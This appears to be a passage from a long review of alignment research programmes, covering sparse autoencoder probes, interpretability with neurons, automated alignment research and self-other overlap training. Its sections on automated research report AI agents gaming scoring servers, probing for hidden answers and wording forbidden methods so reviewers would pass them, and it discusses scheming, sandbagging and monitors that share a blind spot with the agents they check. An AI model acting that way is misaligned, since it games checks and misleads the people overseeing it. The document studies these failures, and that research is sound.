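The team expected ordinary probes to do at least as well as SAE probes on familiar kinds of examples. It thought a probe restricted to a few SAE features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would have to rely on relevant concepts, such as danger or violence, instead of coincidental patterns in the training data.

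The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, and guessing scores 0.5. Probes using a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes using several features were nearly perfect on familiar examples, but their scores dropped more on unfamiliar ones than the ordinary probe's did, which the team called "the opposite of what we predicted".

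The team then trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. It also fitted ordinary probes to the SAEs' reconstructions of the internal state. On unfamiliar examples, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the real state, or 0.039 lower when the SAEs had the extra training, so the SAEs were losing information that the task needed.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. A feature that responded to question marks separated the two kinds of training example well, and the team realized that only the harmless set contained questions. It fixed this and similar accidental differences before comparing the detectors. The ordinary probe benefited from these fixes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority, citing this test, several failures elsewhere and the shortage of convincing successes.

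### More comparisons

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines. They tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods would help someone who could already choose the best of the five, when data was plentiful, when it was scarce, and when one answer was much rarer than the other. They also compared SAE probes directly with an ordinary probe when some labels were wrong and when the test examples differed from the training examples. SAEs gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions.

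In Kantamneni and colleagues' main setup, SAE probes beat the standard methods only 2.2 percent of the time. This rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use the whole text instead of its last word or symbol, but fell to 8.7 percent when the standard methods could use the whole text too. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a good alternative.

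A feature's label can mislead. One feature labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations of them, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. An overseer relying on a "deception" feature might similarly miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, tested SAEs on two Gemma models at two tasks, steering the model's answers toward a concept and detecting a concept, with 500 concepts for each task. For steering, an AI judge rated whether the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by further training. The best detection method used the difference between the model's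 average internal states on texts with the concept and on texts without it. SAEs were "not competitive" on either task. Wu and colleagues also introduced a rival method of their own, but they published their data and code so that others could check the comparison.

To look for a reason, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made 3,200 features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers, and trained four SAE designs to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71 percent of the variation in the data. Yet three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best found 43 percent, almost exclusively the most common ones. This is worrying for enumerative safety, because a model might represent a dangerous aim only rarely, and an SAE could then miss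 it.

They also trained SAEs on real models while keeping some parts random or close to random.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels fit features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If the usual measures showed that an SAE had found a model's real concepts, the gaps should have been much larger. But "partly random" is a loose description, because one version let up to 36 percent of each direction's squared length point away from its random starting direction, which leaves some room for learning. The results are better evidence that the measures are unreliable than that the features are wrong.

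### Whether the tests were fair

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind results that the test measured whether probes work better when they depend on few concepts, not how well an SAE splits a model's internal state into concepts. Even if the split were perfect, he said, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary one.

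Nanda replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied if they had come close, but thought such a large gap meant they hadn't found the right concepts. This seems right as a criticism of SAEs as practical detectors. It is less clearly right as a criticism of the safety plan, because the plan is most needed when developers don't know a model has a particular aim and so can't collect labeled examples of it.

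Marks thinks much of the value lies in overseeing a model's thinking when no data can isolate the part that matters. His example is ARC's problem of distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what people believe. He and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any gender labels. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive. Similarly, SAEs helped teams discover a model's hidden aim in an exercise, but so did searching the training data by meaning.

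Other results favor SAEs more clearly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that SAEs had done badly in AxBench because their features had the wrong labels. They relabeled features using the tags people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common way of training a model further, though still less well than asking the model. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags that passed their filters, including one for steering ability. Overseers need a feature for the particular concept that worries them, and it may not be among those 50.

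In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), SAE features did better than the model's unprocessed internal states at matching mathematical statements written for different proof checkers. The gains were 0.034, 0.141 and 0.303 for three pairs of languages. For ordinary programming languages, the gain was at most 0.007 and sometimes negative, and comparing the text directly worked better than SAEs on all seven. SAEs may therefore have an advantage when two texts mean the same thing but look very different.

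### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the reason for using SAEs at all. He had helped find the circuit that introduced researchers to superposition, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. He now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the circuit, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car. He also retrained the model with a more modern design, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

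Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He calls this a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing.

That last choice matters a great deal. Cammarata says that a neuron's job often grows by association, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". This is plausible, but an imaginative person can connect almost any two things, as Adler could with his patients. As a control, researchers could mix the texts that activate two unrelated neurons, present them as coming from one neuron, and see how often judges still find one main job.

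*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, relies less on such judgments. In a related Qwen model, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. A judge who read a description of a neuron could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether it would fire, but the comparison was with random text. For a Colorado neuron, random text is easier to rule out than text about Utah. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

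*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it could still add different concepts on different occasions.

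Their result also depends on the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A month earlier, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some parts of the text corrupts the J-lens, and they offered an improved version. The accuracy of the lens is an auxiliary assumption that researchers could check by repeating the count with the improved version.

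Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, SAEs might still be needed elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in neurons but expects something like it in the residual stream, the shared channel that a model's layers use to pass information to each other. The SAEs in the DeepMind test and in Korznikov's experiments on real models worked on the residual stream.

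A readable neuron also doesn't make the whole model readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their error within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A test of Cammarata's 90 percent figure is planned. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that how easy a model is to interpret may depend on which texts researchers examine. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may do something else in the unusual situations that matter most for safety.

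Neurons should be judged by the same practical test as SAEs, and so far their results are similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also report that steering with neurons works about as well as trained methods, and that neurons help auditors find hidden behaviors. Neither use requires training an SAE first.

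### New predictions or repairs

Lakatos would ask whether SAE research predicts new facts or only explains away its failures. There is a good case that it has mostly done the latter. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in detecting concepts. Researchers kept improving how well SAEs reconstructed a model's internal state with few features, but Korznikov's experiment suggests that an SAE can do this well while missing most of the real concepts. Superposition, the central assumption that Lakatos would call the programme's hard core, is now also in doubt, at least for neurons.

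But Jørgensen and Hansen did what Lakatos wanted. They blamed the labels, an auxiliary assumption, and so predicted that better labels would improve steering. Better labels did improve it, including in a part of the model that Jørgensen and Hansen hadn't used to develop their method. The result for proof languages was also new. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still call SAEs a valuable tool and present another version, so the programme is still active.

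The two readings are partly about different programmes. The programme of listing all of a model's concepts looks degenerating, because the evidence that SAEs miss rare concepts has grown and nobody has shown how to find the missing ones. The more modest programme of using SAEs to suggest what to investigate has had some success, although simpler methods often work too. There is also no clearly better programme to switch to yet, since nobody has shown that neurons are better than SAEs for finding dangerous aims.

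A direct test would give some models a hidden aim and leave others unchanged. Separate teams would then examine the models, one using SAEs, one using neurons and one using only the models' behavior. No team would be told what kind of aim to look for, and each would predict beforehand how many aims it would find and how many false alarms it would raise. If the SAE team did no better than the behavior-only team, defenders of SAEs could not easily blame the choice of task, because the safety plan is meant to find unknown aims.

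### Scores

| Question | As first stated, 2023 | With later work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 1 | 2 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | 1 | 2 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer argument | 1 | 1 |

In 2023, an outsider could have trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) but would have had to guess how to use its features to detect a dangerous aim in a model. Researchers have since published complete procedures for labeling features and building detectors from them.

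The key step is to find dangerous aims that nobody has thought to look for, and to know that none have been missed. SAEs can help find such aims because they don't need labels, but they give no assurance that all of them have been found.

The early evidence was mostly that features looked meaningful, but features from a random network can look meaningful too. The 2025 prediction about unfamiliar examples gets a 2 because the DeepMind team stated an expectation that the result could contradict, and it did. Unlike Anil Potti, the team accepted the failure, published it and moved much of its effort elsewhere.

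Outsiders have tested SAEs on public benchmarks, but only for detecting and steering known concepts, so adversarial evaluation gets a 1. The transfer argument depends on larger models still representing concepts as sums of a few directions that an SAE can recover. Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4, but they haven't shown that SAEs recover the same share of a model's concepts as models grow. Nobody knows what that share is, even for a small language model.

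## Having AI systems do the alignment research

Every proposal so far has left a hard step for researchers to solve later. Another plan is to have AI do that work. Developers would build a system good enough at alignment research to find out how to align its more capable successors, and people would check its answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence.

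The key step is recognizing a correct solution. An AI that writes a thousand alignment proposals is useful only if someone can tell which would work. Choosing a proposal that only looks right could be worse than having none, because people might then build a superintelligence.

### From Leike's proposal to the laboratories' plans

In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment instead of a full solution. In software, the term means the simplest version of a product that is worth releasing. Leike's version was an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning the next AI. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet.

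Leike's main argument was that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with it. He found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of one himself. He wondered how good the best of a hundred, or a million, machine-written ideas would be.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that building an AI that can safely do alignment research is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. Once built, it would give people much faster help with the remaining alignment work.

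OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. The podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) introduces a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever that gave itself four years to align superintelligence, starting with a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluation instead of ideas, which would make Leike's claim about judging even more important.

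### Whether judging is easier than inventing

Judging work is easier than producing it in some fields but not in others. A mathematical proof is usually easier to check than to find. But in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepted that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. He limits his claim that judging is easier to academic research, including alignment research.

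Critics of the 2022 proposal replied that a search for ideas that look good to a reviewer will also find ideas that fool the reviewer. Suppose one machine-written idea in 100 is correct and looks better than ordinary mistakes, and one in 1,000 is a trap that is wrong but looks better still. A reviewer who picks the best-looking idea will pick a trap whenever the pile contains one.

| Ideas in the pile | Chance that the reviewer picks a correct one |
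|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

Generating more proposals helps at first, because one of them is more likely to be correct, but eventually does harm, because one is more likely to be wrong in a way that reviewers find convincing. With these numbers, Leike's best of a hundred proposals would be fairly useful, and his best of a million would almost certainly be wrong. Training an AI to win reviewers' approval has a similar effect, even if it then writes only one proposal.

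Defenders answered that the same reasoning would also rule out relying on human research. People write convincing papers that are wrong too, and if nobody can recognize a good alignment proposal, nobody will adopt a good one from a human either. The critics' best response was that human mistakes are mostly honest and nobody has selected them for getting past a reviewer. Human researchers can also examine how they arrived at an idea. This seems right, but it also suggests that the problem can be reduced by training an AI to imitate how careful researchers work, since it would be under less pressure to produce convincing but wrong proposals than an AI rewarded for every approval.

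Another critic pointed to AES, a widely used cipher. Cryptographers had spent far more effort learning what makes a cipher good than anyone spent designing AES, and they still can't prove it is secure. Judging a cipher may now be easier than inventing one, but only because of that earlier research. Alignment is a young field and has much less research to rely on.

Leike conceded part of this. He doubted that people without AI help could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, though he wasn't certain they would fail when judging the work of the first AI systems useful for research. Rejecting good proposals matters less, since the AI can write more. He was fairly optimistic about people with AI help, but the plan then depends on methods such as debate, whose key step is unsolved.

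### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research, which differ in how hard they are to check. "Number-go-up" research, which is common in work on making AI more capable, is judged mainly by whether some clear measurement improved. "Normal science" is judged by whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes, or by whether the mathematics is correct. "Conceptual research" deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle, so people have to rely on thinking about them.

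Conceptual research is the hardest to check because people who think carefully about the same argument often disagree, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have been much less successful at reaching agreement than in physics or biology. Alignment research can't avoid conceptual questions, because even if an experiment shows that a method makes present models honest, researchers have to rely largely on conceptual arguments to decide whether that is evidence about a superintelligence.

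Yudkowsky's *Cat-Belling Problems* gives an example of experts judging badly. In 2022, the funder Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays disputing its estimates that human-level AI would probably arrive around 2050 and had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. According to Yudkowsky, an essay already existed that correctly explained why 2050 was too late, yet every prize went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risks. He chose this case with hindsight, and one contest can't show how often such judges fail. But the judges were well informed, had time and money, and were evaluating the kind of argument that an AI doing alignment research would give them.

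Carlsmith's answer is to automate the research that people can check and use the results to get better at checking the rest. AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on debate, reading models' internal states, and how behavior learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith adds that much of alignment resembles biology or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problem, since they want AI to do other kinds of science.

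Carlsmith recognizes limits to this. Even with AI help, it seems hard to get ordinary crowd workers to judge new research in string theory, and alignment experts could be in the same position. The commercial solution might also arrive too late, after AI has sped up the development of more capable AI.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In late 2023, Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team ran an experiment meant to resemble people supervising something smarter than themselves. They used a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labeled examples, often wrongly, and they trained a stronger model on those labels. They hoped for what they called weak-to-strong generalization, in which the stronger model learns the intended task and doesn't copy the weak model's mistakes.

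They measured this by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. For example, if the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the student gets 75 percent, then

PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

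When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, the best method brought GPT-4 to roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was clearly better than the weaker model but well below what GPT-4 could do. One difficulty is that the stronger model, like the human simulator in ARC's contest, may learn to copy the mistakes of whoever supervises it.

Researchers can calculate the PGR only because they have the correct answers. If a superintelligence were working on questions that nobody can answer, researchers couldn't measure the ceiling, so they would have to trust that a method with a high PGR on questions with known answers also worked on these.

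### Agents that improve a number

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. The copies shared findings and code, and could submit answers to a server that returned a PGR. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

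Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the student would get 67 percent of the questions right at a PGR of 0.23 and 89 percent at 0.97.

The comparison favored the agents somewhat, since they worked for a combined 800 hours and could check their scores as often as they liked. A better test is whether their methods work on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which is still twice the human baseline. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

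The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the failure is weaker evidence against the best method than the summary suggests. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract a good enough signal from the larger model, and they list other ways to extract one. It is reasonable to blame this auxiliary assumption, which they could test by trying those alternatives.

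The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran the programs whose correctness they were supposed to predict. Some found hidden answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers could understand what the agents had done, so they were able to detect these tricks and disqualify the entries.

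*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) went from one problem to ten, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents couldn't copy behavior from a stronger model, and an attempt didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

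A score of 0 on a test meant no improvement over the untrained model, and 1 meant perfect behavior. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. If a method scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average would be 0.6 but the geometric mean would be 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by neglecting a test. Another test stayed hidden from them, and their leading method improved the hidden score for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

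For comparison, 28 alignment researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures. The agents did better on all seven, passing the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't direct. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck.

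In *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark responded to the April result by asking when machines will be able to choose their own research directions well. In the August study, which partly answers his question, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people still did the part of the work that required conceptual judgment, which was deciding which failures mattered and how to measure them.

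In one experiment that came closer to the full plan, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the model's score on that same audit.

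Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some had planned how to describe a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it. The agents, the reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8. If that model has a blind spot, the agents and their overseers share it, so the true rate could be higher.

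### Errors without sabotage

Both studies gave the agents a number to improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute paper by Irving and three co-authors, considers research that has no such number. It argues that having AI systems do alignment research could fail even if they don't sabotage the work.

In one version of this approach, each generation of AI helps people estimate how likely the next generation is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is low enough, people deploy the next generation, which then helps assess the one after it. The estimate depends on many judgments that have no clear standard and that people tend to get wrong, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a large one.

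An AI that learns from human approval will still make mistakes on these judgments, mostly ones that people don't notice. Some may also be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that would reveal the test to the model being tested.

A second problem arises even if every study is correct. Suppose we start with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten studies all find nothing wrong. A safe model would pass every study, while a scheming one would have a 50 percent chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

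But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every study. The chance of a scheming model passing all ten is then

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 percent. That is more than 90 times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any of the studies. AI researchers add to the problem, both because of their shared training and because they can produce so many papers that people have trouble finding the connections.

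Scientists usually correct shared mistakes through repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance, the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The paper argues that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because the experiment that exposed their mistake might be the release of a misaligned AI.

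Leike sees more room for correction. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so researchers can find and fix a failure before the next model. This has worked for failures that are visible and survivable, but it doesn't address the errors described in the paper, which stay hidden until a model is too capable to correct. More steps also mean more chances for error. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of correctly approving the next, ten approvals in a row would all be correct only about 60 percent of the time.

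### Who would recognize the answer

Even if some researchers could recognize a correct solution, the people in charge might not listen to them. Nate Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that without a mature science of AI, it is too hard to build a bureaucracy that reliably tells real solutions from fake ones. One company would tell officials that its model rarely misbehaves, another that its tests show no deception, and a third that its AI systems are working on the problem. It may be that nobody understands these systems well enough to continue, but the people with the most money and status would have reasons not to say so.

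Soares thinks officials might cope if several teams could explain how current models work and predict their strange failures in advance. Regulators could then follow the scientists' consensus without judging the theories themselves. This condition is demanding but useful, because people could check whether a team had met it.

Yudkowsky compares the plan to the half-built perpetual motion machine that the Feynmans examined. The first half is building more capable AI, and developers can easily see that this is working. The second half is having that AI solve alignment, and he knows of no publicly scrutinized way to check whether its answers are honest or correct. He considers the plan more dangerous than the machine, which would only have failed to run, and likens it to launching an airplane that can't land.

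The comparison is unfair in one respect. Physics rules out the machine, but nobody has shown that people can't learn to recognize a good alignment solution. Carlsmith's plan to experiment on methods of checking is also an attempt to build the second half, though the experiments with agents have mostly tested the first half.

### Which versions could be shown wrong

The plan to have AI systems do the alignment research is unfalsifiable in its vaguest form. Yudkowsky complains that people now say, "Oh, we will ask Fable to solve it," referring to one of Anthropic's Claude models. If Fable fails, they can say that the next model will be smart enough.

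The claim that agents can reduce a failure people already know how to measure is easy to test, and the evidence so far supports it. But the claim has little bearing on the key step, and it is consistent with both Yudkowsky's position and the May paper's.

The key claim is that people with AI help can tell correct alignment research from convincing mistakes. The May paper suggests several ways researchers could test this claim before relying on it. They could have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and see how many a team of reviewers finds. They could also use finished studies whose results are too recent for the AI to have learned, or have non-experts judge work that experts can check.

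In a good test of the plan, experimenters would train some AI authors to win reviewers' approval and others only to imitate careful researchers. Supporters would first predict what share of the flawed papers the reviewers would reject. If critics are right, training for approval should make flawed papers more convincing without making the research much better, and the reviewers should catch fewer errors as the authors become more capable. If the reviewers instead caught errors just as reliably as the authors improved, that would be the best evidence yet for the plan, though only for questions that someone can already answer.

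The plan also requires that the first AI researcher not be scheming. Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI could withhold its best work as well as sabotage the research. Researchers could train some models to scheme to test whether overseers catch them, though a model that learned to scheme on its own might be harder to catch.

### Scores

| Question | Leike's proposal, 2022 | With later work, late 2026 |
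|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 1 | 1 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | 0 | 1 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer argument | 1 | 1 |

Leike named training methods that might be good enough for a first AI system that does alignment research, but left much of the plan open. An outsider can now run the published code for problems with a clear measurement, but would still have to guess how to use thousands of AI-written studies to decide whether a model is safe.

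The key step is for people to recognize good work, and Leike gave a real reason to expect that they could. His reason holds where experiments or proofs can settle the matter, but not for convincing mistakes in conceptual research. Using AI to help catch those mistakes is still mostly a hope.

In 2022 Leike named no result that would count against the plan. The later experiments could have failed, especially on the hidden tests, but critics had little reason to expect failure on problems where results can be clearly measured. Soares, Yudkowsky and the May paper have attacked the plan in public, but only with arguments. Nobody has yet run a large-scale version of the contest with hidden errors.

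The transfer argument holds only if people and their AI assistants can still judge the work as the AI systems doing the research improve. Chen and colleagues showed that training methods can carry over to larger models, but this doesn't show that reviewers can still judge those models' research. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers catch fewer errors in alignment research as the AI that writes it becomes more capable.

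## Proposals from outside the field

Most of the proposals so far came from people with recognized positions in alignment research, but consultants, engineers and philosophers make them too. The same five questions apply to their texts. Four examples show how much these texts can vary. One describes an experiment that a stranger could repeat in about an hour on a single rented processor, and another gives a critic nothing definite to test.

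### Self-other overlap

AE Studio, a consulting business, spends its profits on alignment research. It now works with several established research groups, so it is only partly an outsider. One of its proposals, self-other overlap (SOO), is to train a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. The idea comes from empathy research, in which people who make extreme sacrifices for others show more overlap between their brain's responses to their own distress and to other people's, and people with psychopathic traits show less.

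Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, give a language model pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They record the model's internal activity at one layer for each prompt, as two lists of n numbers, a and b, and train the model to reduce the average squared difference:

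L = [(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²] / n.

If the lists were (1, 3) and (1, 5), the loss would be (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The loss is zero when the model processes both prompts identically at that layer. The training includes no examples of honest answers.

The main test is a story in which the model and Bob are in a house with a cheap item in one room and an expensive one in another. Both want the expensive item, but only the model knows where it is, and Bob asks the model for its location. Pointing Bob to the cheap item counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each model five times and tested it on 250 versions of the story, with items and rooms not seen in training.

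| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After SOO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

These are large reductions. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a drop from 95.2 to 15.9 percent for the same Mistral model, so the starting rate probably depends a lot on the setup. The two larger models also became almost entirely honest in two new stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7 percent of the time in the treasure hunt and 59.2 percent in the escape room. The larger models lost 0.4 to 0.5 points on a ten-point test of general ability.

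It is less clear that overlap caused the honesty. A thief choosing for itself will pick the room with the expensive item. If training makes the model treat Bob's question the same way, it will name that room to Bob, which is the honest answer in this story. The model may therefore have learned to point to valuable things rather than to answer honestly. Researchers could check by having Bob ask where the cheap item is, because an honest model would then name the other room. They could also repeat the training with pairs of prompts about Bob and Alice, leaving the model out. If deception fell just as much, overlap between self and other would not be the reason.

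Carauleanu and colleagues checked that the trained models could still identify where Bob believed an object was. Two were right every time and the third 95 percent of the time, so training had not removed the distinction between the model and Bob. The evidence on overlap was weaker. In one set of Gemma's layers, the average difference between self and other didn't change at all, even though its deception almost disappeared. The team then found a reduction in another set of layers. Those may be the right layers to measure, but the team chose them after the first set had shown no change.

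They also trained agents in a simple game. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the real goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows it. The blue agent earns a reward for luring the red one to the fake landmark. SOO training made the blue agent's internal activity similar whether or not the red agent was nearby, and it then behaved much like an agent with no reason to deceive. This may be because it hardly registered whether the red agent was there. If so, it would also ignore a red agent that needed help, but nobody has tested this.

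Critics mainly object that people often want an AI to treat them differently from itself. Otherwise, an AI that sees a person wanting coffee may want the coffee for itself, as a robot might in inverse reinforcement learning. Carauleanu and colleagues hope to keep useful distinctions by changing only one layer, choosing the prompts carefully and penalizing any loss of ability. But somebody then has to decide which distinctions are useful, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

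Another objection is that later training could erase the overlap. Suppose an AI learns from reward, and the overlap makes it expect a reward whenever Joe eats a cookie. When he does, the AI gets nothing. If each missing reward halves the expectation, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten cookies. A supporter replied that human brains presumably have some way to protect empathy from this, and agreed that researchers should find out what it is. Researchers could start by giving SOO models more ordinary training and measuring whether the deception returns.

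Some critics also expect a sufficiently capable AI to notice that it is not the same as other people and undo the training. They may be right, but the same objection would apply to almost any method of giving an AI good aims. SOO's supporters think it has a better chance than most methods because it changes how the model represents people, rather than only rewarding good behavior, which a scheming model could fake.

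*Artificial Empathy* (2026) takes inspiration from self-other overlap (SOO) but calls it mainly intuition-driven and notes that it depends on correctly identifying how a model represents itself and others. Nobody outside AE Studio seems to have published a replication, although all fifteen training runs took about 65 minutes on one processor.

### Simulation Theology

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes training AI systems to take seriously the possibility that they live in a simulation whose purpose is to develop humanity, a worldview Habdank calls Simulation Theology. The paper first appeared in February, and a revised version from the autumn has a much better test plan.

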